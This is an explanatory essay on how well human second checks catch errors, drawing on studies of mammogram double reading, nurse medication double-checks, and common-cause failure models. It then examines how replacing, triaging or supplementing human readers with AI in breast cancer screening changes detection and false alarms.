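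A second check also protects only the part of the task it performs. The mammogram software that Strigini and colleagues studied marks suspicious areas to help a reader notice them, but the reader still decides whether they look like cancer. If the two together overlook 5.6% of cancers and the reader wrongly dismisses a tenth of the rest, they miss about 15% overall. Better marking can't reduce the wrong dismissals, for which the reader remains a single point of failure.

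Evidence from software is mixed on whether a second check matters less as the first one improves. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compared single programs with groups of three that decide by majority vote. In one experiment, the average group was 19 times as reliable as the average single program. As the researchers removed the worst programs from the comparison, this advantage fluctuated and at one point reached 92 times. In another experiment, groups were 12 and 64 times as reliable in the two conditions where single programs did worst, but only two to five times as reliable in the four conditions where single programs did best.

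### How engineers allow for dependence

Engineers can rarely measure the difficulty of every case, so they use simpler models. The nuclear industry led much of this work, as Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note. The best-known method is the beta-factor model, in which β (beta) is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly:

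βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, both components fail about once in 10,000 times, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, and a third identical component would not reduce that part. The same applies to people reading mammograms. If a tenth of each reader's misses were tumours that lay outside the image, those tumours would amount to 2% of all cancers, and adding more readers of the same image would not find any of them.

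Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered what happens when one person does a job and another checks it, and called full independence between the two "most unusual". Their method sorts dependence into five levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the formula for each level. The formulas give the chance that the checker fails once the first person has made an error, and N is the chance that the checker would fail if the two people were independent.

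| Dependence | Formula | Result if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 5.95% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Under high dependence, a checker who would miss 1 error in 100 when working independently therefore misses about half of the first person's errors. Making that checker more careful would hardly help. Even if N fell to zero, the checker would miss half of those errors under high dependence, a seventh under moderate dependence and a twentieth under low dependence.

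Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with someone checking their own tax return. If the person adds a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence is high. Adding it in the opposite direction makes dependence low, although a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day and starting afresh makes the second calculation practically independent of the first. But a person who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way a day later. The value of a second check therefore depends on the kind of error, even when the same person does the checking.

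Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, with certain failure weighted at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. If both people are equally error-prone, this weight is exactly ρ, the correlation used earlier. The invented correlation of 0.3 therefore falls between moderate and high dependence, and the 0.8 from the English screening data is well above high.

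The weights look more precise than they are. Yang and Park point out that the weights never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They re-estimated the weights using data from students running a simulated reactor start-up, and the eight pairs of actions they list gave values from 20% to 100%. These estimates are also weak, because each is based on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and they concern successive actions by one person, not one person checking another. Still, they suggest that analysts should be wary of assuming low dependence without evidence.

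### The price of a second check is more false alarms

The invented pairs miss few cancers because they act whenever either member flags a scan. This rule suits a system in which acting is always safe. Bishop describes a "fail-safe pair" of programs, often used to shut down a reactor, which takes the safe action if the two disagree. An unnecessary shutdown costs money but leaves the reactor safe. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, the pair has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for three programs that decide by majority vote.

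Recalling a healthy woman is less harmful than missing a cancer, but it still does some harm. In the study of 99,013 English screens, the second reader raised more than six false alarms for every extra cancer found. The invented example now has 100,000 women attending screening, 1,000 of whom have cancer. Every reader, human or AI, also wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and the two human readers' false alarms have a correlation of 0.3.

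| Who decides | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 200 | 4,950 |
| Two people, if either flags | 88 | 8,242 |
| Two people, only if both flag | 312 | 1,658 |
| Two people, with an arbiter for disagreements | 144 | 3,304 |
| One AI | 100 | 4,950 |

Compared with a single reader, acting when either of two readers flags a case cuts missed cancers by more than half but adds about 3,300 false alarms. Requiring both readers to agree removes two-thirds of the single reader's false alarms but misses 112 more cancers.

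The two readers agree about most women, so an arbiter needs to look only at the 6,800 or so scans on which they differ. If the arbiter is right about three-quarters of those, the three together miss fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms than a single reader. They still miss more cancers than two readers would if a flag from either were enough, because the arbiter sometimes overrules a correct flag and never sees the cancers that both readers missed.

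A fair comparison between the AI and the two people has to count false alarms as well as missed cancers. The people miss fewer cancers than the AI only if the clinic recalls every woman whom either of them flags, which causes far more false alarms. If the clinic made the AI more sensitive and accepted that same number of false alarms, the AI might miss fewer than 88. If the two people use an arbiter, they miss more cancers than the AI but raise a third fewer false alarms.

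The assumed success rate of three in four is demanding for an arbiter. In the earlier example with 600 cancers, hard cases made up a sixth of all the cancers but nearly a third of those the two readers disagreed on. An arbiter who looks at the same image in the same way will find many of them hard too.

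## How reliable were the human checks?

Whether AI removes anything valuable depends on how well the human checks worked. The evidence on this is fairly good for mammograms but much weaker for medication checks, although hospitals have relied for decades on nurses and pharmacists to catch mistakes.

### What a second reader adds to the first

Arbiters in English breast screening seem to do their job well, even though they look at the same images as the readers they overrule. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of routine results for 805,206 women at 33 centres. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration the centres recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first readers would have recalled alone. The centres still found more cancers than the first readers would have, because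 only the second reader had spotted 627 of the 7,055 that screening detected, or roughly one for every 1,300 women screened.

Those 627 cancers were less dangerous on average than the others. The invasive ones were smaller, and about 31% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct), compared with 22% of the rest. Screening is meant to find cancer early, but some of these tumours would never have harmed the woman, so treating them does not help her. A count of extra cancers therefore overstates the benefit, though nobody knows by how much.

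In data from 28,636 women in Spain, double reading did not significantly increase the number of cancers detected, and Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) judged it poor value in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. At the English rate, a second reader would have found about 22 more cancers in a group that size, a difference that chance could easily hide. Dropping a reader may also save little money. In the Netherlands, radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of each screen in 2014, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*.

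The benefit of a second reader depends a good deal on who that reader is. Among the eight radiologists in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading followed by discussion raised the share of cancers caught from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. In one case, the first reader flagged a cancer, but the pair dismissed it after discussion.

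### How often staff catch a wrong prescription

In 1993, investigators visited 11 wards at two Boston hospitals at least once a day for most of six months, looking for drug errors that had injured a patient or could have. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced 130 of the errors to a doctor's order. Staff stopped 63 of these before the drug reached the patient, and nurses caught 55 of the 63. But staff stopped only 2 of the 126 errors made as a nurse gave the drug, because usually nobody was left to catch them.

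Staff were much better at catching wrong doses than other errors. They stopped 35 of the 50 orders for a wrong dose but only 28 of the other 80 mistaken orders. A nurse can compare a dose with the usual range but may have no such standard for judging whether the doctor chose the right drug.

The Boston figures probably overstate how reliably staff caught errors, because the investigators relied partly on errors that staff reported. Auditors who searched patient records at two Sydney hospitals found 539 prescribing errors likely to cause harm (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, *What are incident reports telling us?*, 2015). Staff had noticed only 118 of them and filed incident reports on about seven. A hospital that compared incident reports before and after automating its prescriptions would therefore learn very little about the errors its staff had been catching.

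Pharmacists are a useful but incomplete check on prescribing. *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors* (2009) compares ways of finding errors on one British surgical ward. In the first four weeks, pharmacists found 48 of the 135 known errors, and reviewers who read the records afterwards found 93. They found at most seven of the same errors. The overlap may be small partly because pharmacists' corrections removed the evidence from the record, but it also suggests that people who check in different ways find different errors.

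Doctors usually act when a pharmacist objects. In *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, doctors resolved 392 of the 417 errors that the researchers could follow up. But pharmacy technicians had set aside only 1.3% of 145,574 prescriptions for a hospital pharmacist to check, so the check depended on the technicians and their software picking the right ones.

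### Second opinions change some diagnoses

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 observational studies of patients who had asked for a second opinion. In a national American programme, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 15%. Among patients with lung cancer, the second opinion differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases and on the treatment in 37%. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* cites studies across specialties in which between 2% and 60% of patients received a new diagnosis, with about 10% in general internal medicine.

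Many of these patients sought another doctor because treatment had failed or because they doubted the first one, so a second opinion would probably change fewer diagnoses among patients in general. These patients also tended to be richer and better educated, so this check protected some people more than others. A changed diagnosis may also be a new mistake, and most of these studies measured how often doctors disagreed, not who was right.

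Many errors got past every check. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023) that wrong or late diagnoses kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. They multiplied the number of people who get each dangerous disease by the share of cases doctors miss and the share of misses that cause serious harm. An error in either share would change the total, and their plausible range ran from 598,000 to just over a million.

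Andrew Auerbach and colleagues examined individual records instead, in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (2024). Reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of 2,428 such patients at 29 American hospitals, and judged that these errors had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. These were some of the sickest patients, so the rates don't apply to everyone in hospital. Neither study includes errors that a colleague caught in time, but both suggest that human diagnosis was not well protected against error.

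### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, but the evidence that this works is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. Only two of those three measured the effect on errors. In one, at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower when two people had checked the drug. The other was a simulation in which the researchers planted a wrong dose. Most nurses missed it even with a double check, though 33% of the double-check group caught it, compared with 9% of the single-check group. The simulation was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference, and the two groups were handling different drugs.

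*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked independently for 36 of these, or 1%. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had calculated. Double-checking was not significantly linked to fewer errors among the doses that required it. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

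The results were better when the rules let nurses decide whether to double-check. They did so for about a quarter of the remaining 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those than for the rest. Perhaps nurses asked for help when something looked odd, and a colleague who knows there is a reason for doubt pays more attention. But more careful nurses may also have asked for more checks, in which case the second nurse's check explains less of the difference.

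Simulations show that a check can take place and still catch no errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check but caught none. In 14 cases, they checked the incorrect step and approved it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with planted hazards, the median participant performed one of the seven items in the double-check.

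The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies were scarce, but it defended the judicious use of independent checks. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The Sydney study is strong evidence against the primed checks that nurses usually perform, but it included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checks work. It does show that a rule requiring two people is not enough to make their checks independent.

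### Why the second person may add so little

A nurse who hears "five milligrams, is that right?" only has to decide whether five sounds plausible. To check independently, she would have to read the order and work out the dose before hearing her colleague's answer. Swain and Guttmann would say that a check primed in this way has much higher dependence, meaning the second nurse is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Doctors can be influenced in the same way. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that when the first reader of a mammogram wanted a recall, English second readers who could see that opinion agreed 67% of the time, compared with 61% for those who could not.

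The nurse preparing a drug may also expect her colleague to catch any mistake, while the colleague may assume that the preparation was careful. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift of responsibility and notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior. The review, which covered 14 studies, also found practical obstacles that a hospital cannot fix by telling nurses to concentrate, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available.

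Shared training is a less visible reason for two people to miss the same error. In the Boston study, the most common immediate cause of error was not knowing enough about the drug, which led, for example, to nurses infusing drugs too fast. If two nurses learned the same wrong rate on the same ward, the second could check independently and carefully and still approve the mistake. A pharmacist, who was trained differently, might catch it. For this kind of error, choosing a checker with different knowledge matters more than hiding the first person's answer.

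### Sagan's case that extra checks can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that adding checks can make a system less safe. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he applied the argument to nuclear sites, where many people wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

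A new safeguard can itself cause a failure. Suppose that one guard in 1,000 would help a thief. With 10 guards, the chance that at least one would help is about 1%, and with 100 it is nearly 10%. More guards offer better protection against outsiders, but a single traitor among them may be enough for a theft. Safety equipment can also cause failures. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

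Sagan's other two mechanisms involve how people respond to a backup. They may put in less effort because someone else is also responsible, as the nurses sometimes do. Or an organisation may take more risks because it believes the backup protects it. NASA managers tolerated damage to one rubber seal in the space shuttle's booster joints partly because there was a second seal behind it. Both seals failed on the cold morning in 1986 when *Challenger* launched and broke apart.

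A small loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second reader if the two tend to miss the same cases. With the correlation of 0.8 found in English screening, the two people in the earlier example, who each miss 20% of cancers, together miss 16.8%. If having a partner made them slightly less careful and each missed 24%, the pair would miss 20.4%, which is more than the 20% one careful reader would miss alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the less careful pair would still miss only 11.2%, so less correlated errors also give some protection against reduced effort.

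Most studies of double reading could not detect this effect. They use the first reader's results to measure single reading, but that reader knew that a colleague would also read the images. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* acknowledges that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If they would be more careful alone, the benefit of a second reader is smaller than the published figures.

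Sagan's argument has good replies. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had already described a case where overlapping human checks seemed to work. On American aircraft carriers, many people watched each landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Critics of this research point out that carriers have money, constant practice and strict discipline that most workplaces lack. Still, the carrier case shows that people do not always become careless when many share responsibility.

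The danger also depends on what the extra person can do. A corrupt guard can open a gate, whereas a poor second reader of mammograms mostly wastes time and raises false alarms, unless their presence makes the first reader less careful or they talk the first reader out of a correct suspicion. Managers can limit shirking by recording each reader's decisions separately and comparing them with later diagnoses. Sagan did not claim that redundancy never helps. His argument is most convincing for two nurses who sign one form together, and much less convincing for readers who can't see each other's decisions and whose results are tracked separately.

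### Noise is a cost until someone compares the answers

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters to set prices about 10% apart for the same case, but the median difference was 55%. If the company charges one customer far too much and another far too little, it has made two mistakes, even if the average price looks right.

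They split error into two parts. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average. When statisticians measure error by squaring it, the two parts add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Averaging four independent judgments of the same case halves the noise but doesn't change the bias. Variation between underwriters therefore harms a customer who gets only one underwriter's price, but the company could use that variation to set a better price by averaging four underwriters' prices.

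The decision to recall a woman is yes or no, so two readers who disagree can't compromise, and someone has to find out who is right. Breast screening is unusually well equipped for this, because an arbiter can review the images and the clinic can then do an ultrasound or a biopsy. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses and no further test to take knows that at least one doctor is wrong, which may be a good reason to delay surgery, but she still has to guess which diagnosis, if either, is right.

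Even with double reading, whether a cancer is caught depends partly on luck. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two readers caught 62% to 77% of cancers, depending on the radiologist. Some of that variation comes from differences in skill. If a clinic trained its weakest readers to match its best, the first reader would miss fewer cancers, leaving fewer for the second to find, and the women screened would be better off.

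### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a satellite system designed to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

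Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike to be overwhelming, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He also knew that the satellite system was new and doubted its reliability. Neither reason came from the satellites' readings. If his job had been only to confirm that the screen showed five launches, he would have done so.

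Ground radar offered a check with different sensors, but it could not detect a missile until the missile rose above the horizon, several minutes after the satellites would have detected it. Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false. He also thought his civilian education had helped, since his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. An officer with the same information but a different background might have passed the warning on.

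The story is famous because he was right. If the United States had launched a small first strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. His judgment was sound because a fault in a new system was much more likely than an attack with five missiles, and he was in a position to know that. Other officers and the country's leaders would still have had to act on his report before a nuclear launch, and radar would soon have shown no missiles, so nobody can say what would have happened if he had reported the attack as real.

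## What happens to the second check when AI reads medical images?

Breast screening offers the best evidence on what happens to a human check when AI takes over part of it, because programmes with double reading recorded each reader's decision and could find out years later which women had cancer. Researchers have tried AI in three roles there. It can replace the second reader, so that one person and one program judge each scan. It can triage the scans by risk, so that two people read the suspicious ones and one person reads the rest. Or it can serve as a third reader alongside two people. Some researchers have also simulated triage in which nobody reads the scans that the AI rates as safest.

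These arrangements differ most in how many people are left to catch a cancer that the AI misses.

| Arrangement | People who read a scan the AI passes | People who read a scan the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader | One | One, plus arbitrators if needed |
| AI triage | One | Two, plus arbitrators if needed |
| AI as a third reader | Two | Two, plus a consensus meeting |
| AI triage with unread scans | None | One or two in most versions |

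### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with an AI system from Google, using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The system could not process about 9% of cases, such as those of women with breast implants, and these would still need two human readers. For the rest, the researchers paired the first reader's original decision with the second reader's, and then with the AI's.

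Most earlier studies only simulated what arbitrators would do when a person and an AI disagreed. In this study, 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. They could see the human readers' opinions and the areas the AI had marked, as they would in a clinic.

After arbitration, the person and the AI together caught 49.2% of cancers, and the two people caught 48.0%. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. The detection rates look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those diagnosed between screens (interval cancers) and those found at the next screen three years later. Many of these may have been invisible on the original images.

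Replacing the second reader therefore caused no measurable loss in performance. Given the study's margin of error, sensitivity with the AI could be up to about 0.7 percentage points lower than with two people. The centres would have needed 46% fewer screen readings but 53% more arbitrations, which the researchers estimate would still save about 40% of reading time.

### Why most of the AI's extra cancers disappeared

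The totals were similar after arbitration, but there was a large difference before it. For each group of cancers, the table gives the share that at least one member of the pair flagged and the share that remained after arbitration.

| When the cancer came to light | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
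| Between screens | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since a cancer only counts as found at the original screen if the original readers flagged it. The lower two rows are more informative. Of the 371 cancers that came to light later, the person and the AI flagged 124, while the two people flagged 51. After arbitration, those numbers fell to 31 and 21. Pairing a person with the AI more than doubled the number of future cancers flagged, but the arbitrators dismissed most of them.

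Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. Some of these decisions were reasonable. The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, and in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position, no box was in the right place. An arbitrator who looked at the marked spot and saw nothing wrong was correct about that spot. But in 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer.

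Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbitrators. Three-quarters of the 93 women had older images for comparison, which the AI did not use. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have been reassured by seeing no change since the last screen. The arbitrators also had a hard job, because more than nine in ten of the cases they reviewed were harmless. They correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 false alarms, about 25 for every cancer they wrongly dismissed.

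A clinic that accepted every AI warning would therefore recall far too many healthy women. But arbitration limits what an independent check can add. A cancer that the first reader found hard to see is often hard for the arbitrators to see too, and the AI's warning then has no effect, even when it is right. Extra imaging would give the arbitrators new evidence. Warren and colleagues mention it as a possibility for some women, along with recalling the AI's most confident cases without arbitration.

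### How independent the AI is from the first reader

A larger study of the same system gives a better idea of how often the AI and human readers miss the same cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 115,973 women from five English screening services. The AI alone flagged 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, while the first reader flagged 43.7%. The AI also flagged more women overall, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

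The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, without arbitration. The first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that both human readers had missed, but missed 40 that at least one of the human readers had flagged. Of those 40, 35 were invasive or high-grade, so it would not have been safe to delay diagnosing most of them.

Because the AI is more sensitive than the second reader, it would have found more cancers even if it tended to miss the same ones as the first reader. A rough calculation can show whether its misses were also independent of the first reader's. About 17.3 women in every 1,000 had a cancer by the end of follow-up. The first reader flagged 7.5 of these, the AI flagged 9.3, and at least one of the two flagged 10.2, so both missed about 41% of the cancers. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only 26%. The correlation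 between their misses is therefore about 0.6, compared with about 0.8 for two people in the English double-reading data discussed earlier.

If the correlation had been 0.8 here too, the first reader and the AI would both have missed about 46% of the cancers. By this estimate, the AI's greater independence led to the detection of about five more cancers in every 100, in addition to those detected because of its greater sensitivity. Much of the remaining correlation probably comes from cancers that were not yet visible.

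The AI was therefore a more independent check than a second person, though far from fully independent. The figure of 231 cancers overstates the practical gain, because arbitrators would have dismissed many of them. They would have dismissed some of the 40 too, but in the London study arbitrators dismissed a larger share of the later cancers when AI was involved. Most of the second readers in Kelly and colleagues' data could also see the first reader's opinion, so blind second readers might have found some of the cancers credited to the AI.

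### A threshold that was wrong for every scan

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on new patients at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. Its results did not affect anyone's care. The AI gives each scan a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as a recall. The researchers had used images from around 2016 to set the threshold for each of the two services involved.

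After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers were flagging 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked scans by suspicion about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images. One likely cause was newer X-ray equipment. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also become less inclined to recall women, and the mix of patients had changed.

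The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. First readers at both services had a recall rate of 4.7% at the time. The researchers had aimed to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader, so its rate at the second service was still well outside the target.

A badly set threshold affects every scan the AI reads at that service from the first day. A person can also become too cautious or too relaxed, but that affects only the scans that person reads, and different colleagues usually provide the second opinion. If the threshold had gone live, it would first have caused far more arbitrations. That might have harmed women indirectly, since arbitrators who face hundreds of extra false alarms may pay less attention to each one.

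This error was easy to notice. The opposite error would have been much harder to spot, because an AI that flags too few women produces a low recall rate, which can look like an improvement. The London test included only 73 women whose cancers were found at that screen, so if the AI's miss rate had doubled from 10% to 20%, it would have missed only about seven more cancers, spread over two months and two services. If a human reader still looks at every scan and the AI starts clearing women with cancer whom the human reader recalls, the clinic can see the disagreements soon after the biopsies.

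Faults can also affect one group of women more than others. Only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system came from Siemens machines, which make up about 16% of the machines in English screening. Warren and colleagues found that the AI arrangement caught fewer cancers on Siemens images than two people did, but that group had only 35 cancers, so the difference could easily be chance. The larger study found similar performance across manufacturers. The worry about Siemens images is reasonable but unproven for this system, and a clinic with Siemens machines would want to check the system's performance on them before relying on it.

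### Sweden's trial of AI triage

The strongest evidence that a screening programme can safely drop many second readings comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, because it randomly assigned women to be screened with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's full results for about 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022.

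In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored every scan from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes how radiologists then read the scans. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's marks, and one read scans scoring 8 or 9 with the marks visible. Only scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists, who could both see the marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

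| Outcome | AI triage | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. It also found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Removing all second readings would cut the workload by about half, so most women in the AI group must have had only one human reader.

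Interval cancers matter most for judging the loss of the second reader, because they include cancers that a better check might have caught. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

Most of the rise in sensitivity to 80.5% came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest came from fewer interval cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it goes up whenever screening finds more cancer. If screening had found only 5.0 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, as it did in the control group, the AI group's lower rate of interval cancers would have given a sensitivity of about 76%. Many of the additional cancers were small and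 invasive, and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. That seems likely, although some of these tumours might never have harmed the woman, and cancer rates at later screens would help to show how many.

Even on a cautious reading, MASAI is good evidence against the idea that removing a second human reader must make screening less safe. However, the trial tested the AI's marks and the targeting of second readings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the result. Sweden also invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In England the gap is three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next screening.

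Under triage, unlike in ordinary double reading, a scan loses its second human reader if the AI mistakenly gives a cancer a low score. Detection then depends on one radiologist, who may look less closely because the computer rated the scan low-risk. The program's accuracy at the low end of its scale therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

Updating an AI model can change which women get a second reader. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study using Norwegian screening data, a newer version of a model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Under a rule like MASAI's, more women with cancer would have had two readers after the update. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%.

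Other studies' detection results are broadly consistent with MASAI's. Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about a million screens and found that neither triage nor replacement clearly changed the number of cancers found. Triage reduced recalls by 11%, while the effect of replacement on recalls varied widely. But only two of the 13 studies were prospective evaluations or randomised trials. Most simulated the AI's role using old records, so they could not show how radiologists would behave knowing that a program had already sorted their scans.

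### Adding AI without removing anyone

A clinic can avoid choosing between human and AI readers by keeping both radiologists and adding the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and every scan that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting.

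The three readers together found 115 cancers, ten of which only the AI had flagged. But the extra check also raised the number of scans sent to the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, and the clinic recalled 838 women instead of 689. That is about 14 additional false alarms for each additional cancer.

The AI also missed 13 cancers that at least one radiologist caught. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that does not respond to hormone treatment. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly. But the AI did better on lobular cancers, which often form no obvious lump. It flagged 13 of 14, while an average radiologist would have caught seven. These numbers are small, but the AI and the radiologists seem to have been good at finding different types of cancer.

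In the same data, a second radiologist contributed much less when the first had the AI. An average radiologist alone found 88 of the 115 cancers, and adding another radiologist raised the total to 105. One radiologist with the AI would have found 110 or 111, so adding a second would have found only four or five more, with 134 more recalls. Some clinics might still want to find those four or five cancers, especially if they were aggressive.

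All these figures leave out cancers that nobody found at the time. The German researchers did not wait to see which women developed cancer later, so if the consensus meeting dismissed a correct AI warning, the study counted it as a false alarm. The London study suggests this could happen quite often.

### The UK's EDITH trial

The UK's EDITH trial is comparing replacement and triage directly. The £10 million trial began recruiting in November 2026, with plans to invite nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang Jiawei (2026) of the news agency Xinhua reported that Cambridgeshire was the first of about 30 areas to start. No results are available yet.

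The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. All the women at a given clinic on a given day are in the same group. One group gets two human readers as usual. In another, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI first rates each scan's risk, then one person reads the low-risk scans and two people read the high-risk ones. A scan with a very high AI score always goes to arbitration, even if both readers think it is normal. Someone therefore reviews the AI's strongest warnings, but arbitrators can still dismiss them, as they did in the London study.

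At least one person will look at every image in the trial, but a woman in either AI group may get a normal result after only one person has seen her images, which English screening does not currently allow. Each centre will use one approved AI product, chosen at random, so the results will not depend on a single company's system. The researchers will also compare the products on stored images from different manufacturers' X-ray machines.

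When a centre joins, two experts may at first read the scans as usual while the AI also analyses them, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). A trial period like this could reveal a threshold as badly set as the one in London before it affected anyone's care.

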